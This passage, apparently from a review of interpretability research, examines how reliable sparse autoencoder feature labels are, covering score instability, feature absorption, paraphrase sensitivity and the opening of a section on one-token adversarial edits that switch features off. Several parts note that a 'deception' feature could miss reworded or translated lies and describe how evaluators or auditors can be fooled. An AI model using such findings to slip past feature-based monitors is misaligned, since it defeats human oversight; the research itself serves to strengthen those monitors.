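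The score also depends on which activating passages are used. Paulo and colleagues drew ten from each tenth of a feature's range of activation strengths, which can expose a label that fits only the strongest passages. In the recipe example, using only the strongest activating passages would raise the detection score of "cooking recipes" from 0.80 to almost 1.

### Early tests on BERT and GPT-2

Doubts about labels based on the strongest passages predate SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia set began with dates and described events, such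 as an air battle in 1940. Those from the novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

To see how common this was, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, or random sentences (29 sets). Two annotators looked at each set without knowing whether it was random, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is at least as troubling as the one for neurons, and researchers have since found high label scores for random SAE dictionaries too.

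Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction differ between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences tend to share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators differed widely in how many they reported.

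Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within a single collection, a common word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs. Fewer than 2% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, though that is still far more than expected by chance. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion may not affect neurons associated with predicting one particular token, especially if the test text is varied. In that study, the top passages for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text. The argument doesn't cover features for abstract concepts.

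Huang and colleagues tested 300 high-scoring GPT-2 labels directly for both kinds of error. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find misses, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label. The labels' average F1 score, which combines the two success rates and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels carried information.

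Huang and colleagues explain that a label with a high simulation score can still make many errors because OpenAI computed the score from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect this error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of this is about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score correlated at only −0.1 with F1, although the narrow range of scores would have weakened any correlation.

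### How repeatable the scores are

SAE features get better scores than neurons, but the dependence on the choice of text remains. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored labels for SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Their main measure is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

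ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
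| Model that writes the labels | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores were stable when the label was reworded or came from a different model, but not when the passages changed. The ten features with the best detection scores on one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the averages; Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections of text.

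A low ratio can have a harmless cause. A feature for programming terms should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia, and the ratio also falls if all the features have similar scores, even when each score is stable. But specialisation can't explain the changes between random draws from the same collection, and van der Ben and colleagues found similar changes between two collections of general web text. The fuzzing results are the most troubling because the fuzzing score agreed best with people. Rewording a label without changing its meaning shouldn't reorder the features. A single published score is therefore weak evidence about a label, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws before relying on the result.

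### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

A poor score may mean that someone described a coherent feature badly, or that the feature has no coherent meaning to describe. Puri, Jain and colleagues designed *FADE* to separate the two. Their framework rests on four assumptions:

- A concept is either present in a passage or absent.
- Each concept is rare in ordinary text, but a large collection contains some examples.
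- A feature is much more strongly active on passages with its concept than on others.
- Changing the feature changes how much of the concept appears in the model's output.

They accept that these won't always hold. The third allows a feature to respond to several unrelated things, as long as its label lists them all.

Each assumption about the feature can fail separately, so the framework has four measures. Clarity is a generation test. A language model writes passages to fit the label, and the measure compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random passages:

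clarity = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability that a written passage activates the feature more strongly than a random one. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages from different parts of the feature's range. A language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the calculation leaves out the doubtful 1s.

Purity uses the same rated passages but gives more weight to the strongest activations. It ranks the passages by activation. For each passage that contains the concept, it calculates the share of passages from the top of the ranking down to that one that contain the concept, then averages these shares. Suppose 5 of 100 passages are recipes, and a feature ranks five unrelated passages first, then the recipes, then everything else. Each recipe outranks 90 of the 95 other passages, so responsiveness is 0.89. But purity is only 0.35, because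 the top five passages aren't recipes.

Faithfulness, in the narrow sense of this framework, tests the output side. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors, have the model continue random passages, and measure how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is off, and R_max is the highest share at any factor. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.2. If no factor increases the share, faithfulness is zero.

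Comparing the scores helps show whether the problem is the label or the feature. One feature labeled "belt" responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate it mention belts, but its clarity is low because new sentences about belts mostly don't activate it. A more exact label would fix this. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its low purity shows that no short label would fit it well.

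Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features at a time, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares neurons with Gemma Scope SAEs of two sizes, and Neuronpedia's labels with those the researchers wrote using improved prompts.

| Features and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, new labels | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
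| SAE with 16,000 features, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Poor labels explain much of the low scores. Relabeling the same SAE features raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57. SAE features had purer activations than neurons but lower clarity, partly because some had labels that were close to the right concept but not exact enough to activate them. The larger SAE did worse on every measure, probably because finer concepts are harder to put into words. In other cases, the features were the problem. Layer 12 had the lowest clarity, responsiveness and purity of the four layers of neurons compared, and many of the 50 features inspected there by hand responded to several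 unrelated things.

They also examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model that other researchers had trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

The measures still depend on a language model's judgement. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 89% of passages overall but only 45% of those GPT-4o rated 1. This is one reason to leave out the doubtful cases. The faithfulness test doesn't check that the altered text still makes sense, and it can't detect a feature that suppresses its concept.

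### Feature absorption

Some false alarms come from the way SAEs learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a feature for a general concept can be inactive exactly where a more specific feature is active, which they call feature absorption. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate dictionary would use two features for it, "starts with S" and "short". But training penalises the SAE for using many features, so the SAE can learn to add the "starts with S" direction to what the "short" feature contributes and switch off the general feature for that word.

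Their proof uses two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ for "starts with S" and f₂ for "short". A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| "short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

For another word that starts with S, the activation is f₁. The general feature has strength 1, the specific one has strength 0, and the reconstruction is exact. For "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂, and the strengths are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is

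(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. But the L1 penalty depends on the sum of the strengths, which is 2 − δ. If p is the frequency of "short" and q the frequency of other words that start with S, the average penalty is proportional to

p(2 − δ) + q

This sum always falls as δ rises, so training favours complete absorption. The proof lets the "short" feature's decoder direction grow longer, which artificially lowers the penalty on the feature's strength. If that length is fixed at 1, the sum for "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. A penalty on the number of active features also favours complete absorption, because complete absorption needs one feature where an accurate dictionary needs two.

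Chanin and colleagues looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B with a spelling task. They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The correct answer is known for every word, so they could count errors exactly. No Gemma Scope SAE performed as well as the probes. The sparser SAEs tended to have letter features that were usually right when active but inactive on many words starting with their letter.

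In an SAE on layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it does not activate on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

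To check that the model uses this contribution, they set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the scores for other letters. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a feature that anyone would label "short".

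"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including some on Llama and Qwen models, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the letter features don't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The count also can't cover layers after 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token. Spelling is a convenient test because its answers are certain, and nobody can yet measure absorption so cleanly for a concept like deception. Training would favor absorption there too, though. If an SAE had a "deception" feature and a narrower one for forged invoices, the first might not fire on a forged invoice.

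An ordinary score would probably miss this. The passages that activate the "starts with S" feature all fit its label, and a small sample may never include "short", which is one word among thousands. Sensitivity tests that don't rely on a written description can check for such gaps more directly.

### More precise labels

Better labels can't fix gaps in what a feature responds to, but they can remove errors caused by loose wording. Puri and colleagues got steady, modest gains from ordinary changes. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, and giving the labelling model 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised it from 0.56 to 0.60. The choice of labelling model mattered more. Clarity was 0.39 with the smallest Llama they tried and 0.61 with GPT-4o.

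Boggust and colleagues write labels in a structured language of "semantic regexes", modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word and a "field" matches a category, such as colours. Labels can combine these or restrict them to a context. The label for a feature that represents times of day followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, which makes it explicit that "p.m." must be present.

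The median structured label was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for two ordinary methods. When the labelling model saw different samples of a feature's activating passages, it wrote the identical structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the ordinary methods. Some of that gain comes from having fewer ways to say the same thing. The structured labels beat the weaker ordinary method on several accuracy measures. They passed a formal test of being no worse than either method on clarity for all three SAEs, but on detection and responsiveness for only one SAE each.

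In one study, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote, for each, three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar one that shouldn't. They did at least as well with semantic regexes for 9 of 12 features. One exception was a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences. The structured label led people to write just "Monday", which barely activated it. Similarly, the label "musician" for a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it. A label written in a formal language can still be wrong, even though its meaning is unambiguous.

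Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents test rival labels on prompts written for that purpose. This is a more direct way to find such errors than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

### Rare inputs and unseen effects

A score describes a feature's behaviour only on the text researchers used. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in batches of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features in its larger SAE never activated. That share fell to 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that never activates gets no label or score, and if it activates only a few times, both are based on very little evidence. This matters most for behaviour that ordinary web text seldom contains, such as a model planning to mislead its operator.

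Except for faithfulness, these scores also don't measure what a feature does to the output. Puri and colleagues tried labels based only on the tokens that a feature promotes. These labels scored 0.29 on faithfulness and 0.38 on clarity, while labels based on activating passages scored 0.21 and 0.57. Choosing labels by clarity would mean rejecting the ones that best predict a feature's effect.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar conflict late in Gemma 2 9B. Features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output. Their "reputation" feature has a clear effect on the output but a detection score of only 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5), so anyone who kept only high-scoring labels would discard it.

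## Rewording the input while keeping its meaning

If a feature tracks cooking recipes, it should stay active when someone rewords a recipe. The scores in the previous section test this only if a sample happens to contain both versions. Other researchers test it deliberately by writing new versions of a text that activates a feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new versions on which it is active.

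### New passages in place of a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left labels out of the test, so that a wrong label couldn't make a good feature look insensitive. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages that activate the feature, each cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
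2. Show these to GPT-4.1 mini and have it write ten new passages that keep whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of them on which the feature is active.

In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because some labels were too general.

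They took 10,000 random features from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They discarded any feature with fewer than 15 examples, and any that was inactive on more than a tenth of its own shortened examples. This left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on automatic interpretability, the usual measure, and 82 of those 1,347 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

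Ten passages per feature is a small sample. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores indicate. Such a feature would almost never score 0.2 or less, but 23 of the 82 did. Eight of those 23 scored zero, although Tian and colleagues suspect that three did so because the new passages began with the relevant words and gave the model no context.

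The 6% also applies only to the fifth of the sample left after removing rare features and those that need more than a few words of context. Tian and colleagues report that, across 112 smaller SAEs, filtering out features that failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

The new passages seem to be fair tests. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the examples, and 83% of 24 passages that did activate the feature. They rated all 16 passages written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated.

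Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The trend held for all seven SAE designs tested, including one intended to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption, which is also worse in wide dictionaries, may partly explain the decline. The true decline may be steeper, because the filters removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest.

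### Near-ties at the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the mechanism behind these failures. (They are a different team from the one that tested GPT-2 neuron labels in 2023.) They had GPT-4o paraphrase texts using different words and sentence structure, and people checked that the meaning was the same. For a feature i, they define sensitivity as

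S_i = P(i is active on a paraphrase of x, given that i is active on x)

averaged over texts x and their paraphrases. A feature drops out if it is active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase.

They worked mainly with TopK SAEs and call k, the number of features kept, the active budget. A feature's active margin is its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff. For example, suppose an SAE with k = 3 gives these scores to a sentence about a band with fans all over the world, and to a paraphrase of it:

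| Feature | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "music" | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| "language" | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| "fame" | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| "borders" | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On the original, "fame" takes the last active place with an active margin of 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02. On the paraphrase, "borders" overtakes it by 0.02, so "fame" drops off the list of active labels even though its score has fallen by less than 4%. If k were 2, the cutoff would lie in the wide gap between 1.42 and 0.82, and the paraphrase would not change which labels are active. A larger budget admits weaker features, whose scores tend to be close together.

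To separate the effect of the budget from that of dictionary size, Huang and colleagues trained three SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 for each combination of three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three budgets. The table shows averages across dictionary sizes. A near-tie is a text with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff.

| Active budget k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie |
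|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the width shifted it by only about two points. Meanwhile, reconstruction error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so anyone choosing an SAE by its reconstruction would pick the one with the least stable rare features.

"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which is frequent for a feature in a large dictionary. In the SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 128, almost three-quarters of the features that ever activated did so too infrequently to be included in any of the sensitivity averages.

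Tian and colleagues found the opposite relationship, in which SAEs with more active features have higher average sensitivity. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. GPT-4.1 mini could reuse wording that all the examples shared, while GPT-4o had to change it. Huang and colleagues also average the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which is not how SAEs are normally used. The effect of k therefore remains uncertain outside their setup.

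The evidence about margins is stronger. Huang and colleagues sorted about 38,000 cases of a feature being selected on an original text into eight equal groups by active margin. Five of the groups show the pattern:

| Active margin on the original | Share that dropped out |
|---|---|
| below 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.31 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% |
| above 4.47 | 0.6% |

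Across all eight groups, about half dropped out. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, in the last available place, for a sentence about the band BIGBANG, with a margin of 0.022. It fell to 155th when the paraphrase called the band "a musical group" instead of "a musical entity".

A JumpReLU feature doesn't have to outrank other features to be active, but its distance from its threshold matters in the same way. In a public Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 9B, about 24% of features dropped out overall, ranging from 61.8% of those nearest their thresholds to 1.5% of those farthest away. Someone reading labels can calculate this distance from the original text alone, and would have good reason to ignore a label whose feature is only just above its threshold.

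### Training features to keep their place

To reduce near-ties, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff. This halved the number of near-ties, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, left more than a quarter of the features dead and made rare features less sensitive.

Their alternative, pairwise rank stabilization, leaves the gap alone and works on the order of the features. During training, it takes an original x and a paraphrase x′ and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

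λ × the average of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′))) over features i active on x

Here a_i(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on that paraphrase. The penalty is zero if the feature's score exceeds this average by at least γ, set to 0.01. Otherwise, training pushes the score up relative to the average.

On 856 texts not used to develop the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points. Reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and the number of dead features hardly changed. The method needs a supply of paraphrases, and the gain didn't carry over well to other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on a small Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

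The features also became more active on unrelated texts, which is a less visible drawback of the change. In a separate comparison, features active on an original text were active on its paraphrase 69% of the time before the change and 75.5% after it. They were active on a paraphrase of some other text 45% of the time before and 51% after. The difference between related and unrelated texts grew by only about one point, which suggests that much of the gain came from features being more active in general. The 45% is also surprisingly high for features that respond to at most one activation in 20, probably in part because the tokens of each text were averaged.

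### Changing the meaning on purpose

A feature active on every input would have perfect sensitivity. To rule this out, researchers also need to change the relevant part of the input and check that the feature changes with it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

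They used an image generator to build two sets of paired pictures. synCUB has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. synCOCO has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object, such as an umbrella, disappears from an everyday scene. The rest of the picture should stay the same.

The researchers match each attribute to a group of up to three features instead of giving each feature a written label. Using ordinary photographs that people have annotated, they pick the feature whose activity best fits the annotations, set aside the photographs it accounts for, and pick the next feature to fit the rest. A group counts as active if any of its features is active.

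They then compare the two pictures in each pair. For the attribute that the edit adds, Δ_add is the share of pairs in which its group switches on minus the share in which it switches off. Δ_rem is the same calculation for the attribute that the edit removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose the edit in each of 100 pairs changes a plain breast to a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "plain" group switches on in 10 and off in 30, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.55. Features unaffected by the edit, including ones that were always active, would score zero. In synCOCO, the edits only remove objects, so Δ_add is set to zero.

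Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as they should. One established measure of whether features have a single meaning barely distinguished them from trained SAEs, and another did not distinguish them on the bird images.

Features that matched annotations well didn't always respond correctly to edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked in a much smaller dictionary and then fell sharply. With 1,024 features, matching on both datasets got worse once each image could activate more than 32 of them. Larger dictionaries didn't always hurt, and one SAE design on DINOv2 kept improving up to the largest size.

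A match between a feature and a label can be misleading. For the feature that best matched "sports ball", the four pictures that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a picture might not affect such a feature at all.

The edits are imperfect, and Klotz and colleagues put the remaining error rate in synCUB at roughly 10%. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. The researchers call the test causal, but they intervene on the picture rather than the feature, so the result concerns input-side faithfulness and doesn't show how the features affect the model's output.

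### Features that track wording

When a feature drops out after rewording, this counts against its label only if the label names a meaning. A feature for words that start with S, for example, should drop out when "short" becomes "brief". Huang and colleagues accept that some of their rare features may encode wording, and they leave open how many drop-outs involve a concept that people would recognise. This objection applies less to Tian and colleagues, whose prompt asked for passages that preserve every trait the examples share.

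Features that track wording seem to be common. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 features from a standard SAE, trained on individual tokens. A feature passed their test if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The others didn't all track wording, since a feature with no consistent pattern would also fail. When the researchers trained an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of its features passed.

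They also tested features chosen to detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. "Wait" is a typical cue, but it also appears where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". When they removed such cues from passages but kept the change of plan, the feature from the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the cases, while those from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. A user who had labelled either token-level feature "backtracking" would have been relying on a few cue words.

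*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No feature met the paper's full definition of a reasoning feature.

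Ma and colleagues suggest that the penalty on active features favours such cues. Suppose a cue word has strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same energy (the sum of the squared strengths) spread at random over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue survives at 0.8, while the rest provably keeps at most 5.4% of its original energy. The proof assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it explains how an SAE could come to favour cues but doesn't show that this happens in practice.

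The most direct evidence about labels comes from features whose labels name a meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with paraphrases checked by native speakers. Karne selected Gemma 3 27B features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described content. He then checked whether these features were active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which the feature was inactive.

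| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The English figures probably make the features look more robust than they are, because every feature had already passed a test on a Russian translation of the same paraphrase. The two Serbian versions use the same words in different alphabets, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap between them at layer 53. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that failures were most common in the forms that are probably rarest in the model's training data, though he couldn't confirm that their rarity was the cause.

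Changing the alphabet altered the set of active features less than changing the words did. Karne measured overlap as the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. Overlap averaged 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts and 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase. His smaller study of 30 sentences and their paraphrases, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), had found a similar order, with 0.58 for a change of script, 0.54 for a paraphrase and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The features are therefore not tied to spelling, but rewording a sentence still replaces a substantial part of the active set.

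When a feature stops activating, the model may still represent the concept. Karne points out that a more general feature may activate instead, but he didn't check which features became active. Someone watching only a feature labelled "deception" could still miss a reworded or translated lie, because that feature could stay inactive even if the model represented the lie with other features.

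## Changing one token to shift the features

Testing features on paraphrases shows how they behave under ordinary rewording, but not how badly they can fail. If one replacement word in 10,000 switches a feature off, a test with ten paraphrases will almost certainly miss it, but someone trying to evade the feature needs to find that word only once. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for the small changes to a text that disrupted its features most in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that changing one token could often replace most of the active features, with seemingly little effect on the language model. They published a revised version in March 2026 as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

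### Earlier attacks on image labels

Research on worst-case changes began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar weakness in explanations, which can be very different for nearly identical inputs. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) credits them with an early test that compares how much an explanation changes with how much the input changes.

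The first attacks on concepts were aimed at TCAV, a method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other pictures. This gives a direction v for the concept. The concept's influence on a class, such as "zebra", is

S = ∇s(a) · v

where a is the activation for a picture and s(a) is the network's score for the class. S is positive if moving the activation towards "stripes" makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. When the researchers altered other images so that the network took them for zebras, the distribution of concept scores differed from that of real zebras. They suggested using this difference as an alarm for attacks.

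Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that concept scores are easy to attack. They altered only the pictures that define the concept, not the classifier or the pictures of zebras, and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. TCAV then no longer rated stripes as important for recognising zebras. With another set of altered pictures, it rated corgis as important for recognising honeycombs. Striped pictures altered to mislead TCAV on one network also misled it on two networks with different designs, and even random noise shifted the results.

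Labels for individual neurons are vulnerable too. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added faint random noise to the images used to label neurons, and up to 28% of the labels in the deeper layers changed. Some of these changes were probably minor, since the old and new descriptions in the last layer they tested had an average similarity of 0.83, where identical descriptions score 1. When they instead designed the alterations to change the labels, altering fewer than 10% of the images changed the labels of more than 80% of neurons, including one that went from "buses" to "beds". They imagine an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to skin colour, using test images supplied by the developer of a biased model. The developer could alter the images so that those neurons received harmless labels.

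In both studies, the attacker tampers with the evidence that a label is based on. Li and colleagues keep the labels fixed and change the text being explained, to study which labels appear for it.

### An assumed map from text to concepts

Li and colleagues start from an ideal that nobody can compute. They assume a true concept map, f_c, which turns a text x into a list c of the concepts it contains and the strength of each. If an SAE's features corresponded to real concepts, its list of feature strengths, z, would match c almost one to one. With d_c as the distance between two lists of concepts and d_z as the distance between two lists of features, the match can fail in two ways:

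- Similar concepts, different features: d_c is small but d_z is large.
- Different concepts, similar features: d_c is large but d_z is small.

In the first case, a trivial edit to a recipe switches off the "cooking recipes" feature. In the second, a tax form activates much the same features as the recipe, and someone reading the labels would think both texts are about food.

Since f_c is unknown, Li and colleagues measure the distance between the texts instead. They use edit distance, d_x, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. To connect this to meaning, they assume that f_c is bi-Lipschitz, which means that two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, satisfy

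L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

for every pair of texts. The right-hand inequality guarantees that changing one token changes the concepts only a little. The left-hand one guarantees that texts with many different tokens also have different concepts.

Suppose L₁ is 1, L₂ is 2, and the original text differs from an unrelated text by 20 tokens. Changing one token of the original moves its concepts by at most 2 units. The altered text still differs from the unrelated one by at least 19 tokens, so their concepts are at least 19 units apart. If the altered text has the same features as the unrelated text, the features no longer reflect the concepts.

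### Counting the features in common

To compare two lists of features, Li and colleagues use the concept overlap ratio:

overlap = |top k features of text 1 ∩ top k features of text 2| / k

They set k to the number of features active on the unrelated text and define d_z as one minus the overlap. The next table gives invented strengths for k = 5. The original text is a sentence about mosques, the altered text differs from it by one token, and the unrelated text is about self-driving cars.

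| Feature | Original | Altered | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "architecture" | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| "religion" | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| "history" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "geography" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "formal prose" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "software" | 0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| "vehicles" | 0 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| "sensors" | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "navigation" | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The original and unrelated texts share only "formal prose", so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The altered text shares three features with the unrelated text, which raises the overlap to 0.6. It also shares three with the original, so by this measure it is equally similar to the original and to the unrelated text about cars.

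The experiments cover four scenarios, depending on whether the search has a target and whether it tries to change the whole set of features or just one.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | Reduce the overlap with the original text | Increase the overlap with an unrelated text |
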